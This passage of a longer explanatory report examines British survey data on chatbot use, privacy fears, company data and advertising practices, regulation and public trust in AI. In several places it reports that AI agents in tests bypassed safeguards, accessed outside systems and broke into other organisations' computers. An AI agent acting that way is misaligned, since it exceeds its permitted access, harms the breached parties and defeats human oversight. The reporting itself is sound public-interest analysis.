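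The groups that use AI most are not always the most likely to seek this support. Enock and Margetts used a statistical model to separate the effects of age, sex, education and political views among weekly users. Its results are given as odds, the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't. A degree raised the odds of using a chatbot for practical tasks by 86%, but made no clear difference to personal support. Men had 32% lower odds than other respondents of seeking personal support, although they use AI more overall. Each additional ten years of age lowered the odds by 26%. If 40% of 30-year-old weekly users sought personal support, the model would predict about 21% for otherwise similar 60-year-olds.

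### What weekly use can mean

According to YouGov, half of Britons use AI every week. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question every Sunday, such as how long to roast a chicken, counts the same in that figure as someone who talks to it every day about her symptoms, her medication and her failing marriage.

After a year, the man has asked 52 questions, and a stranger who read them would learn that he cooks. If the neighbour sends ten messages a day, she has written 3,650, and the stranger would learn about her illness, her state of mind and her husband's behaviour. Her husband may not know that she has described him to a chatbot. What the chatbot's company may do with these conversations therefore matters far more to the couple than to the man.

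Neither is a typical weekly user. Only about a fifth of the weekly users in Enock and Margetts's survey used a chatbot just once a week. In DSIT's figures, 75% of generative AI users used it at least weekly (about 44% of everyone aged 16 and over), and 35% used it at least daily. But DSIT's figure for emotional support suggests that few of the daily users talk to AI about their marriages every day.

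Many people use AI to write, and they can reveal a lot about themselves without meaning to. DSIT found that 58% of generative AI users had used it to write or edit documents, the most common activity, and 16% had sought support with legal or financial issues. A tenant who asks a chatbot to improve a letter about unpaid rent may paste in a name, an address and the size of the debt.

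## What do people fear will happen to their data, and does it happen?

A tenant who pastes a letter with their name, address and debt into a chatbot is sending it to a company, usually an American one. YouGov's summary uses the word "privacy", which covers several worries about what happens next. The company might train its software on the letter without asking, or let its staff read it. A hacker might steal it. Someone might sell it, or use it to choose which adverts the tenant sees. Some of these things are routine and appear in the companies' terms, while the companies deny that others happen.

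### What the surveys measured

The best British figure comes from an ONS survey of 3,510 people aged 16 and over in Great Britain, carried out between 3 and 28 June 2026. The ONS chose people at random from those who had taken part in its earlier surveys, and 40% replied. Asked how AI could negatively affect their lives, 77% chose "using their personal data without consent". The only more common answer, at 81%, was difficulty telling whether news or information is fake. 63% thought AI could increase their chances of experiencing cybercrime, and 7% expected no negative impact.

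These people chose from a list and could pick as many answers as they liked. The 77% therefore measures how many people think AI could lead to misuse of their data, not how much it bothers them. They may not have been thinking of chatbots, because the definition of AI they had read included voice assistants and facial recognition.

Many of the people who chose the answer about personal data use AI. A third of adults said they had not knowingly used it in the past 12 months. Even if all of them chose that answer, 44% of adults would still have both chosen it and used AI, which is about two-thirds of users.

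Men were as likely as women to name each of the harms, but 42% of women thought AI brought more risks than benefits, compared with 34% of men. This may be because women expect to gain less from AI, since 41% of men but only 31% of women agreed that it would benefit them. Among all adults, 38% saw more risks, 13% saw more benefits and 43% thought the two were equal.

Which?'s *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI* is more useful on the reasons, because respondents could explain their concerns in their own words. The polling company Yonder questioned 2,074 UK adults online on 13 and 14 May 2026. Of these, 72% were worried about the security of the data they share, 71% about how businesses collect and use data about them, and 69% about businesses using AI in ways that affect them as consumers.

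Just over half of those worried about security mentioned criminals getting their data and using it to scam them. Those worried about how businesses use data most often said that they didn't know what companies did with it, that companies sold it, or that they had no control over it. Neither question was about AI, though. When people explained why businesses' use of AI worried them, about a third expressed a general distrust of it. Others mentioned mistakes, deliberate misuse, fakes and the difficulty of reaching a person. Some answers mentioned misuse of customer data, but Which? does not list privacy as a main theme. People readily choose personal data as a concern when a pollster lists it, but it may not be the first thing they think of when they think about AI.

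### What happens to a message

Suppose the tenant has a free ChatGPT account. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which was updated in August and covers the UK, OpenAI receives his letter along with the time he sent it, details of his phone or computer, and his IP address, a number that shows roughly where he is. A company in San Francisco is responsible for his data, while OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for that of users in the European Union. OpenAI stores the letter in the United States or another country and keeps it until he deletes it.

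According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in October, the company deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion.

Employees may read the letter. OpenAI says on its help pages that a limited number of its staff and contractors can look at chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support a user has asked for, fix faults, handle legal matters or improve its models. Users can opt out only of the last of these. Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside firms, read a subset of chats, judge the answers and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to those firms, but this doesn't remove a name and address written in the letter. Both companies advise users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

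People are therefore right to fear that staff could read any one of their conversations. But no workforce could read them all, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

The company may also use the letter for training. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text through it and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts such text better. Models sometimes memorise passages and can repeat them, though training does not store the letter as a file in the model. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training is on by default for personal accounts, including those with Plus and Pro subscriptions. To opt out, the user has to turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone".

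That setting does not cover everything. OpenAI promises in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) not to train on new conversations once a user has opted out, but the promise does not extend to earlier ones. If the tenant later clicks the thumbs-up button under an answer, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation for training. Voice chats and the coding tool Codex have separate controls.

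Gemini users lose more features than ChatGPT users when they opt out of having their chats used for training. A ChatGPT user can opt out and keep all their old chats. A Gemini user has to turn off "Keep activity", after which new chats no longer appear in their history and Gemini can't search their Gmail or other Google Workspace apps. Google still keeps those chats for 72 hours and may have people review them for safety.

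Anthropic's Claude also has a training setting. The table compares Claude's storage periods for personal accounts, given in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, with those of the other two.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Only if the setting is on |
| After the user deletes a chat | OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions | Google keeps any copy that reviewers have seen for up to three years | Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, with exceptions |
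| Chats the company may keep longer | Those it needs for security or legal reasons, and those it has already separated from the account for training | Those it needs for security or legal reasons | Up to 2 years if its systems flag a breach of the rules; up to 5 years, without identifying details, if training is on |
| Private mode | Temporary chat: no training, kept for up to 30 days | Temporary chat: no training, kept for 72 hours | Incognito chat: no training |

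Deleting a chat therefore removes most of what a company stores, but not everything. Deletion is least effective once the chat has been used in training. Anthropic says that a deleted chat will not be used to train future models, but that it stays in models the company has already trained and in training runs under way.

Outsiders can sometimes obtain chats too. OpenAI may disclose personal data to the authorities or other third parties when the law requires it, to prevent fraud, to protect people's safety, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. Google hands over information in response to legal requests from governments. Email providers receive such requests as well, but people may tell a chatbot things they would not put in an email.

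OpenAI does not train on chats from its business and education accounts unless the organisation agrees. Google has separate terms for organisations. An employee who uses such an account has better protection from the AI company but less from her employer, because the account's administrators can get access to what she types. If she drafts a complaint about her manager in the company's ChatGPT, her IT department may be able to read it.

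Many British workers may not have that protection from the AI company. Most of those who use AI at work choose tools their employer neither requires nor prohibits, and some of them presumably use personal accounts. If they paste in a customer's details without changing the default setting, OpenAI may train on those details, though the customer never agreed to this and probably doesn't know.

### Is training without consent legal?

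Companies openly do what the 77% fear, and many people may not realise that British law often allows it. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the main law on personal data, an organisation needs a "lawful basis" for using information about people, and consent is only one of several.

OpenAI's legal basis for using the tenant's letter to answer him is its contract with him, because it needs the letter to provide the service he asked for. For training, it relies on its "legitimate interests". Google does the same, but it asks for consent before using voice recordings and live video to improve its services.

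A company can rely on legitimate interests only if it has a legitimate purpose, it needs the data for that purpose, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. It does not have to ask people for permission, but it must consider their objections. This leaves users to find out that training happens, find the setting and change it.

Developers also train their models on text from the public internet, including forum posts, local news stories and staff pages with names and phone numbers. People who never use a chatbot have no setting they can change to prevent this. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, consulted on the practice in 2024. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the ICO concluded that legitimate interests were probably the only lawful basis for collecting such data to train AI, and that developers could find its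 tests hard to pass.

The UK GDPR also gives people rights over data that companies already hold. People can ask for a copy, have mistakes corrected, object to some uses, request deletion, and complain to the regulator, the ICO. Some people now use chatbots to write these requests. In November 2026 the ICO published *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* to help organisations deal with them.

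These rights work much better for a stored chat than for a trained model. A company can find the tenant's letter in his account and delete it, but it can't easily find what the letter changed among the model's billions of numbers. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, Heaton (2026) reports that the ICO accepts that removing someone's details from a model after training is still an unsolved problem. People can ask OpenAI to correct false statements ChatGPT makes about them, but OpenAI says its response will depend partly on what its models can technically do.

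So far, much of the ICO's work on generative AI has been persuading companies to change. In January, ICO (2026) reported that its work had led to changes in products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, including better security and clearer information for users. It also said it had got companies to stop processing data until they could meet their legal obligations. In May, ICO (2026) set out plans for the following year, including a code of practice on AI.

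The largest set of changes came on 8 October. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that ten developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, had made or promised improvements after the ICO pressed them, including clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. The ICO told developers to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data and show that their safeguards reduce the risks, but it did not tell them to ask for consent. If the companies keep their promises, people will find it easier to learn about training and object to it, but training without consent will continue.

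The ICO says it is monitoring progress. It has also opened formal investigations into two of Elon Musk's companies over personal data and the chatbot Grok, including Grok's potential to produce sexualised images. The ICO's next priorities include chatbots that adapt to individual users, such as companion chatbots.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is more critical of the protection people have. It lists problems including a lack of transparency, a lack of effective remedies and the limits of what regulators can do. For example, a person whose old forum post ends up in a training set is unlikely to find out, would struggle to prove any harm, and can't get the post out of the finished model.

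Conversations about health can involve "special category" data, which the UK GDPR gives extra protection. The category also includes details of people's religion and sex lives. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, British and EU guidance for AI developers is broadly similar but differs in how it treats this kind of data.

The law on businesses' use of AI has changed more. New rules on automated decisions, such as a computer refusing someone a loan, took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. They may matter to the 69% in the Which? survey who worried about how businesses use AI. They don't affect the tenant's use of a chatbot, because software that tidies up his letter isn't making a decision about him.

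Companies can also change their terms. Until 2025, people with personal Claude accounts did not have the option of letting Anthropic train on their chats. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced that choice, and existing users had to make it by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. If users agreed, Anthropic could keep their data for five years instead of 30 days.

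The episode supports the fear that a privacy promise may not last, but not the stronger fear that companies quietly apply new terms to everything people have already told them. Anthropic notified its users, let them refuse, and applied the change only to chats started or resumed afterwards. Someone who told Claude about a divorce in 2024 and never resumed the chat was not affected. But users who clicked through the notice without reading it may have agreed to more than they realised.

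### Adverts and sales

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say that they don't sell people's data. OpenAI also says that it doesn't share conversations with advertisers. These are the companies' own statements, but a false one would carry a heavy legal risk.

Using conversations to choose adverts, however, is new in Britain. OpenAI confirmed on 6 June 2026 that adverts were appearing in ChatGPT in the UK, according to PPC Land (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that they had launched there. They appear on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans.

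OpenAI chooses adverts in ChatGPT based first on the current conversation. Someone asking for recipes might see an advert for a grocery delivery service. If the user agrees to personalised adverts, OpenAI can also use past chats, information saved in ChatGPT's memory, and which adverts the user has clicked or hidden. Advertisers may also tell OpenAI what people have bought. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company does not show adverts to users it identifies as under 18, or next to conversations about health, mental health or politics.

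Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not the conversations. They might still learn something from a click. If a debt adviser asks OpenAI to show an advert in conversations about rent arrears and a tenant clicks on it, the adviser can guess what the tenant was discussing. OpenAI says it has safeguards against very narrow targeting, which should reduce this risk. Even so, a click on an advert for debt advice suggests that the person has money problems.

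The tenant can refuse personalised adverts, but he will still see adverts based on the current chat. OpenAI's legal basis for these is legitimate interests rather than consent. Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer at the firm Arbor Law, told Digiday that people on the basic plans could feel pressured to pay if they didn't want OpenAI to use their data for adverts. People on the free plan can turn adverts off without paying, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features, such as making images. That partly answers Westbrook's objection, but people who depend on the free version for long conversations must still choose between seeing adverts and paying.

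People who fear that a chatbot will use their conversations for advertising are right about the free version of ChatGPT. Google does not currently use Gemini chats to show adverts and says it will tell users clearly if that changes.

If a chatbot company failed, its users' conversations could also pass to a new owner. OpenAI's policy allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy or reorganisation "along with other assets". Unlike addresses sold to a marketing firm, the chats could stay with the service, but a company the users hadn't chosen would then hold them. Deleting old chats before a company fails is the surest protection, because it leaves less to transfer.

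### Leaks and theft

In the best-known exposure of ChatGPT conversations, reported by the American magazine Fast Company in July 2025, thousands of chats appeared in Google's search results, including some about highly personal matters. The users had created a link to share a chat and ticked a box that let search engines find it, so no hacking was involved. Many had probably meant to send the chat to one friend or save it for themselves. OpenAI removed the option within days.

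The case supports a narrower fear than the headlines suggested. ChatGPT kept chats private by default, and people who never pressed the share button were not affected. But a user can tick a box without understanding what it does, and a search engine can find the page long before the user notices the mistake. ChatGPT users can still share conversations by link, and they can see and manage those links in the settings menu.

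People's fear of hackers comes largely from outside the AI industry. One man in the Which? survey mentioned attacks on Marks & Spencer, Jaguar and NatWest. The 63% who associated AI with cybercrime in the ONS survey may have been thinking of criminals using AI to write convincing scam messages or imitate a relative's voice, rather than of stolen chats. Still, a collection of millions of private conversations would be valuable to a blackmailer, and OpenAI warns that no transmission over the internet is ever fully secure.

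In October the ICO drew attention to reports that people could also extract training data from models, which may include email signatures, passwords and API keys (the codes that programs use to identify themselves to one another). This is a reason to be careful about what goes into training, but the ICO was referring to material that developers had collected from the internet, so it is not evidence that anyone has extracted a private chat. OpenAI says it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data, but neither promises to catch everything.

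The risk is growing with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. The ICO has asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and uses of agents, following reports that some agents had bypassed safeguards and accessed outside systems. It also asked for evidence about agents by 20 November, which it plans to use in future guidance.

An agent can reveal private information without breaking into anything, because it has to give someone's details to another company to book a table or fill in a form, and it may give too many. Google warns that Gemini can share data with third parties "unexpectedly" and advises people to supervise it closely. When Gemini operates apps on an Android phone, it takes screenshots of what they display, and reviewers may look at the screenshots if "Keep activity" is on. A tenant who asks for a better-worded letter can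 check it before sending it, but if he lets an agent send it for him, he may find out only afterwards that it attached his bank statement.

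## What do people mean when they say they do not trust AI?

YouGov's summary of its October survey lists trust and privacy among Britons' main concerns about AI. People who say they don't trust AI may mean that its answers are often wrong, or that they wouldn't let it book or buy anything for them. They may also be thinking of the companies that make it, or of the government, which supervises those companies and uses AI itself. These views don't always go together. A plumber might rely on ChatGPT to explain a boiler's fault code but never let it order the part, and might distrust the company that runs it.

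British surveys suggest that people are more willing to believe AI than to let it act for them. Regular users believe it most, though nobody has shown that using it makes people believe it more.

### Trusting the answers

On 4 December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 UK adults how much they trusted AI to provide information or recommendations. In total, 28% trusted it, with 25% trusting it somewhat and only 3% a lot. Another 42% distrusted it, including 22% who did not trust it at all, and 26% were neutral. People aged 25 to 34 were the most trusting age group, with 41% trusting it and 34% distrusting it.

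Enock and Margetts found far more trust in the same month. They asked how much people trusted AI chatbots and five other sources on six topics. Each respondent rated the sources on two random topics, so about 670 people answered for each topic. The table shows the share who trusted each source at least somewhat.

| Topic | Experts | Online search | Friends and family | AI chatbots | Newspapers and TV | Social media |
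|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 88% | 90% | 87% | 71% | 57% | 32% |
| Climate change | 91% | 81% | 66% | 70% | 60% | 28% |
| Legal matters | 97% | 85% | 76% | 69% | 42% | 18% |
| Health | 97% | 82% | 80% | 67% | 42% | 19% |
| Elections | 87% | 79% | 80% | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Personal relationships | 78% | 48% | 90% | 38% | 30% | 18% |

Most of this trust is lukewarm. Only 18% trusted chatbots "very much" on health, and only 10% on relationships. People trusted chatbots less than online search on every topic, but more than newspapers and television. Search results now often include AI-written answers, so someone who trusts a search engine more than a chatbot may be trusting much the same kind of software.

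Enock and Margetts found that 67% of respondents trusted chatbots on health, while YouGov found that 28% trusted AI. Part of the difference is that YouGov offered a neutral answer and Enock and Margetts did not. Among YouGov respondents who took a side, 40% trusted AI. Enock and Margetts also had too many regular users in their sample. With a realistic share of weekly users, their figure for health would probably fall to about 60%. Much of the remaining gap of about 20 points may come from the wording. A question about "AI" can bring to mind fake videos or robots, while a question about what a chatbot says on a particular topic reminds people of answers they have found useful.

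YouGov's more recent questions are even narrower. On 20 October 2026, YouGov asked how much people would trust "a specialised artificial intelligence (AI) tool" to give them an accurate medical diagnosis. On 23 November, it asked whether human specialists or a specialist AI program would be better at spotting early breast cancer on a scan. Someone could answer the November question in favour of the program because they think it makes fewer mistakes than a tired radiologist, and still not want a diagnosis from it alone. Neither question covers the more common case of a person describing a rash to ChatGPT.

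Accuracy is the most common worry among people who use generative AI. YouGov surveyed British adults who had used it in the previous three months and found that 57% were concerned about the accuracy of information, 45% about privacy and data security, 34% about ethical problems such as misinformation or bias, 33% about relying on the tools too much and 21% about a lack of transparency. YouGov's article is undated but probably from 2025, because these recent users made up 47% of the full sample, below the 59% that DSIT found in the winter of 2025–26.

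### Trusting AI to act

Letting AI act takes more trust than believing its answers. On 8 December 2025, YouGov asked a separate sample of 1,187 UK adults how much they trusted AI to make decisions or take actions. Just 1% said a lot, 13% said somewhat, and 60% said not much or not at all. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, only 20% trusted it and 56% did not.

Those figures add up to 14%, but the article's list of key findings gives 18%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because shares that round to 1% and 13% total less than 15%. The 18% may be a mistake, since the article gives the same figure for trust in AI in the health sector. The 14% is safer to use because YouGov breaks it down by answer.

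EY's survey of 1,000 UK consumers found a similar share, 14%, who would be comfortable relying on fully autonomous systems. The similarity may be partly coincidence, because comfort and trust are different, but neither survey suggests that more than a small minority would let AI work unsupervised.

YouGov also asked which tasks people would never trust AI with, whatever the circumstances.

| Task | Would never trust AI with it |
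|---|---|
| Acting on their behalf without approval for each action | 72% |
| Making political decisions | 66% |
| Making financial decisions | 64% |
| Handling sensitive personal data | 63% |
| Operating a vehicle without human oversight | 62% |
| Making travel decisions | 42% |
| Officiating in professional sport | 38% |

Only 8% said there was no task they wouldn't trust AI with.

The 72% rejected AI that acts without asking, not all AI agents. An agent that fills a shopping basket and waits for its user to press "buy" would meet their condition. If the same people answered both questions, at least 12% of respondents wanted to approve every step even though they did not say they distrusted AI to decide or act. But an agent planning a week's holiday might ask for approval twenty times, and a user who tires of the questions may start pressing "yes" without reading them.

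YouGov did this fieldwork before the summer of 2026, when reports emerged of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Those reports probably did not make people more willing to let AI act on its own.

### Trusting the companies

Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, published around the start of October 2026. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five are not fans of the AI giants.

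Someone may dislike a company for its chief executive's politics or its data centre's electricity use and still trust it to keep its promises. EY's question was closer to trust, and 43% of its UK respondents trusted companies to manage AI-related data effectively, while 73% worried about someone hacking or breaching AI systems. A respondent could believe that a company means well and still doubt that it can keep criminals out.

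On 25 September, YouGov asked about AI companies' competence, specifically how much confidence people had in them "to be able to control their models" and to stop anyone using those models to hack confidential data. The question covers two separate abilities. A company might keep its own agents under control but fail to stop a customer from using them to hack data, and a respondent who expects exactly that cannot answer accurately.

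People are clearer about whom to blame. In August 2026, after the reports of agents breaking into other systems, YouGov asked who bore the most responsibility for such incidents. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the agents had breached. Those aged 65 and over were somewhat more likely than others to blame the individual researchers or engineers, at 21%.

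Distrust of AI can also be distrust of whoever is using it. In December 2025, YouGov asked about trust in AI in different sectors of the economy and found none in which more people trusted it than distrusted it. Technology came closest, with 28% trusting and 38% distrusting. Entertainment, dining and retail did slightly worse. In health, 18% trusted it and 48% distrusted it, and in financial services 15% did and 53% didn't. The answers don't show whether a customer who doesn't want a bank to use AI thinks the software will make mistakes with her money or expects the bank to use it as an excuse for turning her down.

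### Trusting the government

Only 41% of UK respondents in EY's survey trusted governments to manage AI-related data, about the same as the share who trusted companies. The 2-point difference is too small to mean much in a sample of 1,000. The question was about governments in general, so some people may have had foreign ones in mind.

The British government has two roles here, and people may trust it in one but not the other. As a user of AI, it can make decisions that people cannot avoid, because a benefits claimant can't switch departments the way a customer can switch banks. In late 2024, 59% of adults were concerned about the use of AI to assess eligibility for welfare, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a survey for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes. The 66% who told YouGov they would never trust AI with political decisions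 presumably also want people to stay in charge of government.

The government also supervises AI companies, and many people want it to do more. In August 2026, 61% of Britons told YouGov they supported stricter government regulation of how companies test AI. Some of them probably don't trust the government with their own data, but a person can doubt the government's competence and still prefer its rules to none.

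### Does using AI build trust?

Heavy users trust AI's answers much more than light users do. In YouGov's survey of generative AI users, 59% of those who used it more than six times a week trusted the output somewhat or completely, compared with 24% of those who used it less than once a week. Only 2% of heavy users did not trust the output at all, compared with 11% of light users.

Enock and Margetts found the same pattern after allowing for age, gender, education and political views. Depending on the topic, people who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them. The difference is smaller when expressed in percentages, and on health these figures would mean that roughly 77% of weekly users and 45% of everyone else trusted a chatbot.

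YouGov suggests that trust may be partly "a function of familiarity". Someone who has asked a chatbot two hundred questions has seen that most of the answers work and has perhaps learned which ones to check, while a new user who has read about invented court cases can judge only from such warnings.

But trust may come first, since people who expect good answers have more reason to keep asking. Of every 100 users in YouGov's survey, about 43 trusted the output and 57 did not. Fourteen were heavy users, and about eight of those trusted it. So about 19% of the people who trusted the output were heavy users, compared with 10% of the rest. Even if people who trust AI are only twice as likely to become heavy users, that would explain the high level of trust YouGov found among heavy users without anyone changing their mind.

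People who lose trust may also stop using AI, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. YouGov's trust figures cover only people who had used generative AI in the previous three months. Another 12% of the full sample had used it, but not in that time. They were a fifth of everyone who had ever used it, and some may have stopped because the answers were bad.

Trust doesn't seem to keep rising as people use AI more. YouGov did not publish a trust figure for people who used AI one to five times a week, but its other percentages imply that around 60% of them trusted the output, about the same as among the heaviest users. Familiarity could explain this only if trust grows quickly at first and then levels off. The pattern fits at least as well with people deciding early on whether AI is any good, and using it regularly if they think it is.

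Young adults show most clearly that using AI doesn't always increase trust in it. In December 2025, 20% of all adults told YouGov that their trust in AI had risen over the past year, 24% said it had fallen and half said it had stayed the same. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, who were the most likely to use AI frequently, 33% said it had risen, compared with 11% of people aged 55 and over. But YouGov reports that even more of the young adults said their trust had fallen, so at most a third can have kept the same level of trust. The sample of young adults was small, so it is uncertain whether more of them gained or lost trust, but experience seems to have changed how much many of them trust AI.

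According to TechRadar's *It's not just you*, another YouGov survey found that 55% of 18- to 24-year-olds would get rid of generative AI if they could, compared with 42% of all adults. In December 2025, 58% of that age group were using AI frequently. If both figures held at the same time, at least 13% of young adults used AI frequently but would get rid of it. They might still believe its answers and have other reasons for wanting it gone. For example, a student who gets excellent help with an essay has good reason to wonder whether anyone will pay her to write after she graduates.

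EY reports that scepticism is often highest among the people who use AI most, particularly educated office workers. EY was discussing whether companies and governments can manage data, whereas YouGov asked AI users about the output, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Frequent users may trust AI's answers more than other people do but have less trust in the institutions. EY gives no percentages for this group, so the size of the difference is unknown.

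Both explanations are probably partly true, and a single survey can't show how much each contributes. Finding out would require questioning the same people more than once, which YouGov could do with its panel. It could ask people who have never used AI how much they trust it, then ask them again a year later and see who has started using it. If trust comes first, the more trusting people will be more likely to start. If use builds trust, those who start will gain more trust than people who trusted AI equally at the outset but didn't start.

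Even that wouldn't rule out other causes. A new job could bring both a Copilot account and enthusiastic colleagues. An experiment would be more convincing. An employer with 1,000 staff and 500 Copilot licences could hand them out by lottery and survey everyone six months later, including those who had stopped using their licence. The lottery would make the two groups alike at the start, so a difference in trust at the end would result from getting a licence. The survey would need separate questions about answers, actions and companies, since experience could raise one kind of trust and lower another.

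People's reasons for distrusting AI matter for policy. The Tony Blair Institute, whose polling with Ipsos also linked trust to regular use, argues for a national programme of AI education and outreach, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Such a programme could win over people who distrust AI because they have never tried it. It would do less for those who tried it and were disappointed, or who object to the companies. It might even reduce trust if it taught people to spot mistakes, which would be a good result if they had been trusting AI too much.

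### What people want, and what the law provides

Most people want enforceable rules. When YouGov asked in August 2026 how to prevent further incidents with AI agents, 64% supported making companies legally liable for damage their AI causes and 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing. Fewer supported independent audits before release (42%) or industry self-regulation and voluntary codes (24%). In NatCen's survey, 72% supported laws on AI and 65% said they would be more comfortable if they could appeal to a human against an AI's decision.

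The level of support depends on how pollsters ask. According to the news site TechRound, 89% of people in polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute backed an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. That is more than double the share who chose independent audits in YouGov's survey, although both measures involve outsiders checking on companies. People can easily agree with a single sensible proposal, but may pick only their favourites when they see several at once. These answers also don't show that people would trust AI more once the rules existed, since few people follow what regulators do.

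The remedies also address different kinds of distrust, though none helps a user know whether an AI's answer is correct. Approving each action protects people from an agent's mistakes, an appeal helps someone a bank or benefits office has turned down, and liability gives companies a reason to be careful.

People can already contest a significant decision that a computer has made alone, and ask for a human to look at it, under rules that took effect in February 2026. But Britain has no general law on AI. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) explains that the country relies on existing laws and regulators in areas such as data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety. In September, a government spokesperson warned against assuming that these would always be enough.

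In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, with stricter duties for riskier systems. The government replied on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published two days before that reply, identifies ten gaps in the rules for the most capable models. Several match what the public told YouGov it wanted. The committee says that Britain lacks independent verification of companies' safety claims, and that people lack adequate ways to hold companies liable and get redress. Companies have no duty to report incidents, and the government has no power to halt a model's release. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced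 models, is not a regulator and depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

The committee also argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. That is doubtful for chatbots, because about half of adults now use AI every week, although only 28% trusted it for information in December 2025. The argument is stronger for agents, which most people say they would not leave to act alone, and for public services, where people may have no choice about whether an AI deals with them.

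On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles to a committee of senior MPs: human control at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on safety, and the use of AI for good (transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) put the core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham was mainly worried about companies using AI to build more powerful AI with little human involvement. Control of that kind sounds similar to what the 72% who want to approve each action have in mind, but it wouldn't stop a shopping agent from ordering the wrong item.

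Burnham wants international agreement before a British AI law. Business Quarter reports that he hopes to secure it at the G20 summit of large economies in November 2027, and that the government has set no timetable for its own law.

One change could come sooner, through a clause the government proposed in October to add to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Burnham accepts that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

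A power to test is also weaker than a requirement that every advanced model pass an independent test, and the government opposes one. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea in a BBC interview on 6 December. He argued that Britain could lose access to the leading developers' technology if it made its own rules, because those developers are in the United States and China. Until the law changes, independent testing in Britain will still depend on the companies' consent, which is close to the voluntary approach that only 24% of the public favoured in August.

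## Why do people use a technology that worries them?

The finding would be less puzzling if the people who worry about AI and the people who use it were different people. For example, most of the worried could be pensioners who have never opened a chatbot, while young office workers could account for most of the use. National totals can't rule this out, but they do limit how separate the two groups can be.

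If 75% of adults were concerned about AI and 50% used it every week, between 25% and 50% of adults would be concerned weekly users. These are round figures for illustration, not YouGov's results. Only 25% of adults would be unconcerned, so even if all of them used AI weekly, they would make up only half of the weekly users. The other half, 25% of adults, would have to be concerned. The share would reach 50% if every weekly user were concerned.

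If c percent of people are concerned about AI and u percent use it weekly, the percentage who do both is at least c + u − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of c and u.

At the low end of that range, everyone who is unconcerned uses AI weekly but only a third of the concerned do, which would suggest that worry puts people off. At the high end, two-thirds of the concerned use it weekly and none of the unconcerned do. If worry had nothing to do with use, 37.5% of adults would be both concerned and weekly users. Only a cross-tabulation, which splits the answers to one question by the answers to another, can show which of these is closest to the truth.

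### Two surveys that seem to disagree

In December 2025, 38% of adults told Verian that they were very concerned about people becoming dependent on AI. Of these, 68% used AI tools at least occasionally and 21% used them every day, compared with 69% and 21% of all adults. The very concerned group included about 540 people, so the 68% has a margin of error of roughly 4 points. Worry about dependence could therefore be keeping a few people away from AI, but not many.

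People who ask AI for legal, financial or personal advice are also about as worried as adults overall. They made up 21% of adults in the same survey. Of this group, 60% were concerned about the accuracy of AI's results, compared with 61% of all adults, and three-quarters were concerned about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions, compared with 72%.

In the summer of 2025, the Tony Blair Institute found that 26% of people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of those who had not used it in the past 12 months. The institute calls the first group "weekly AI users", but the label leaves out people who use AI every week only outside work. The figures cover only the 1,868 respondents in work, about half of the full sample.

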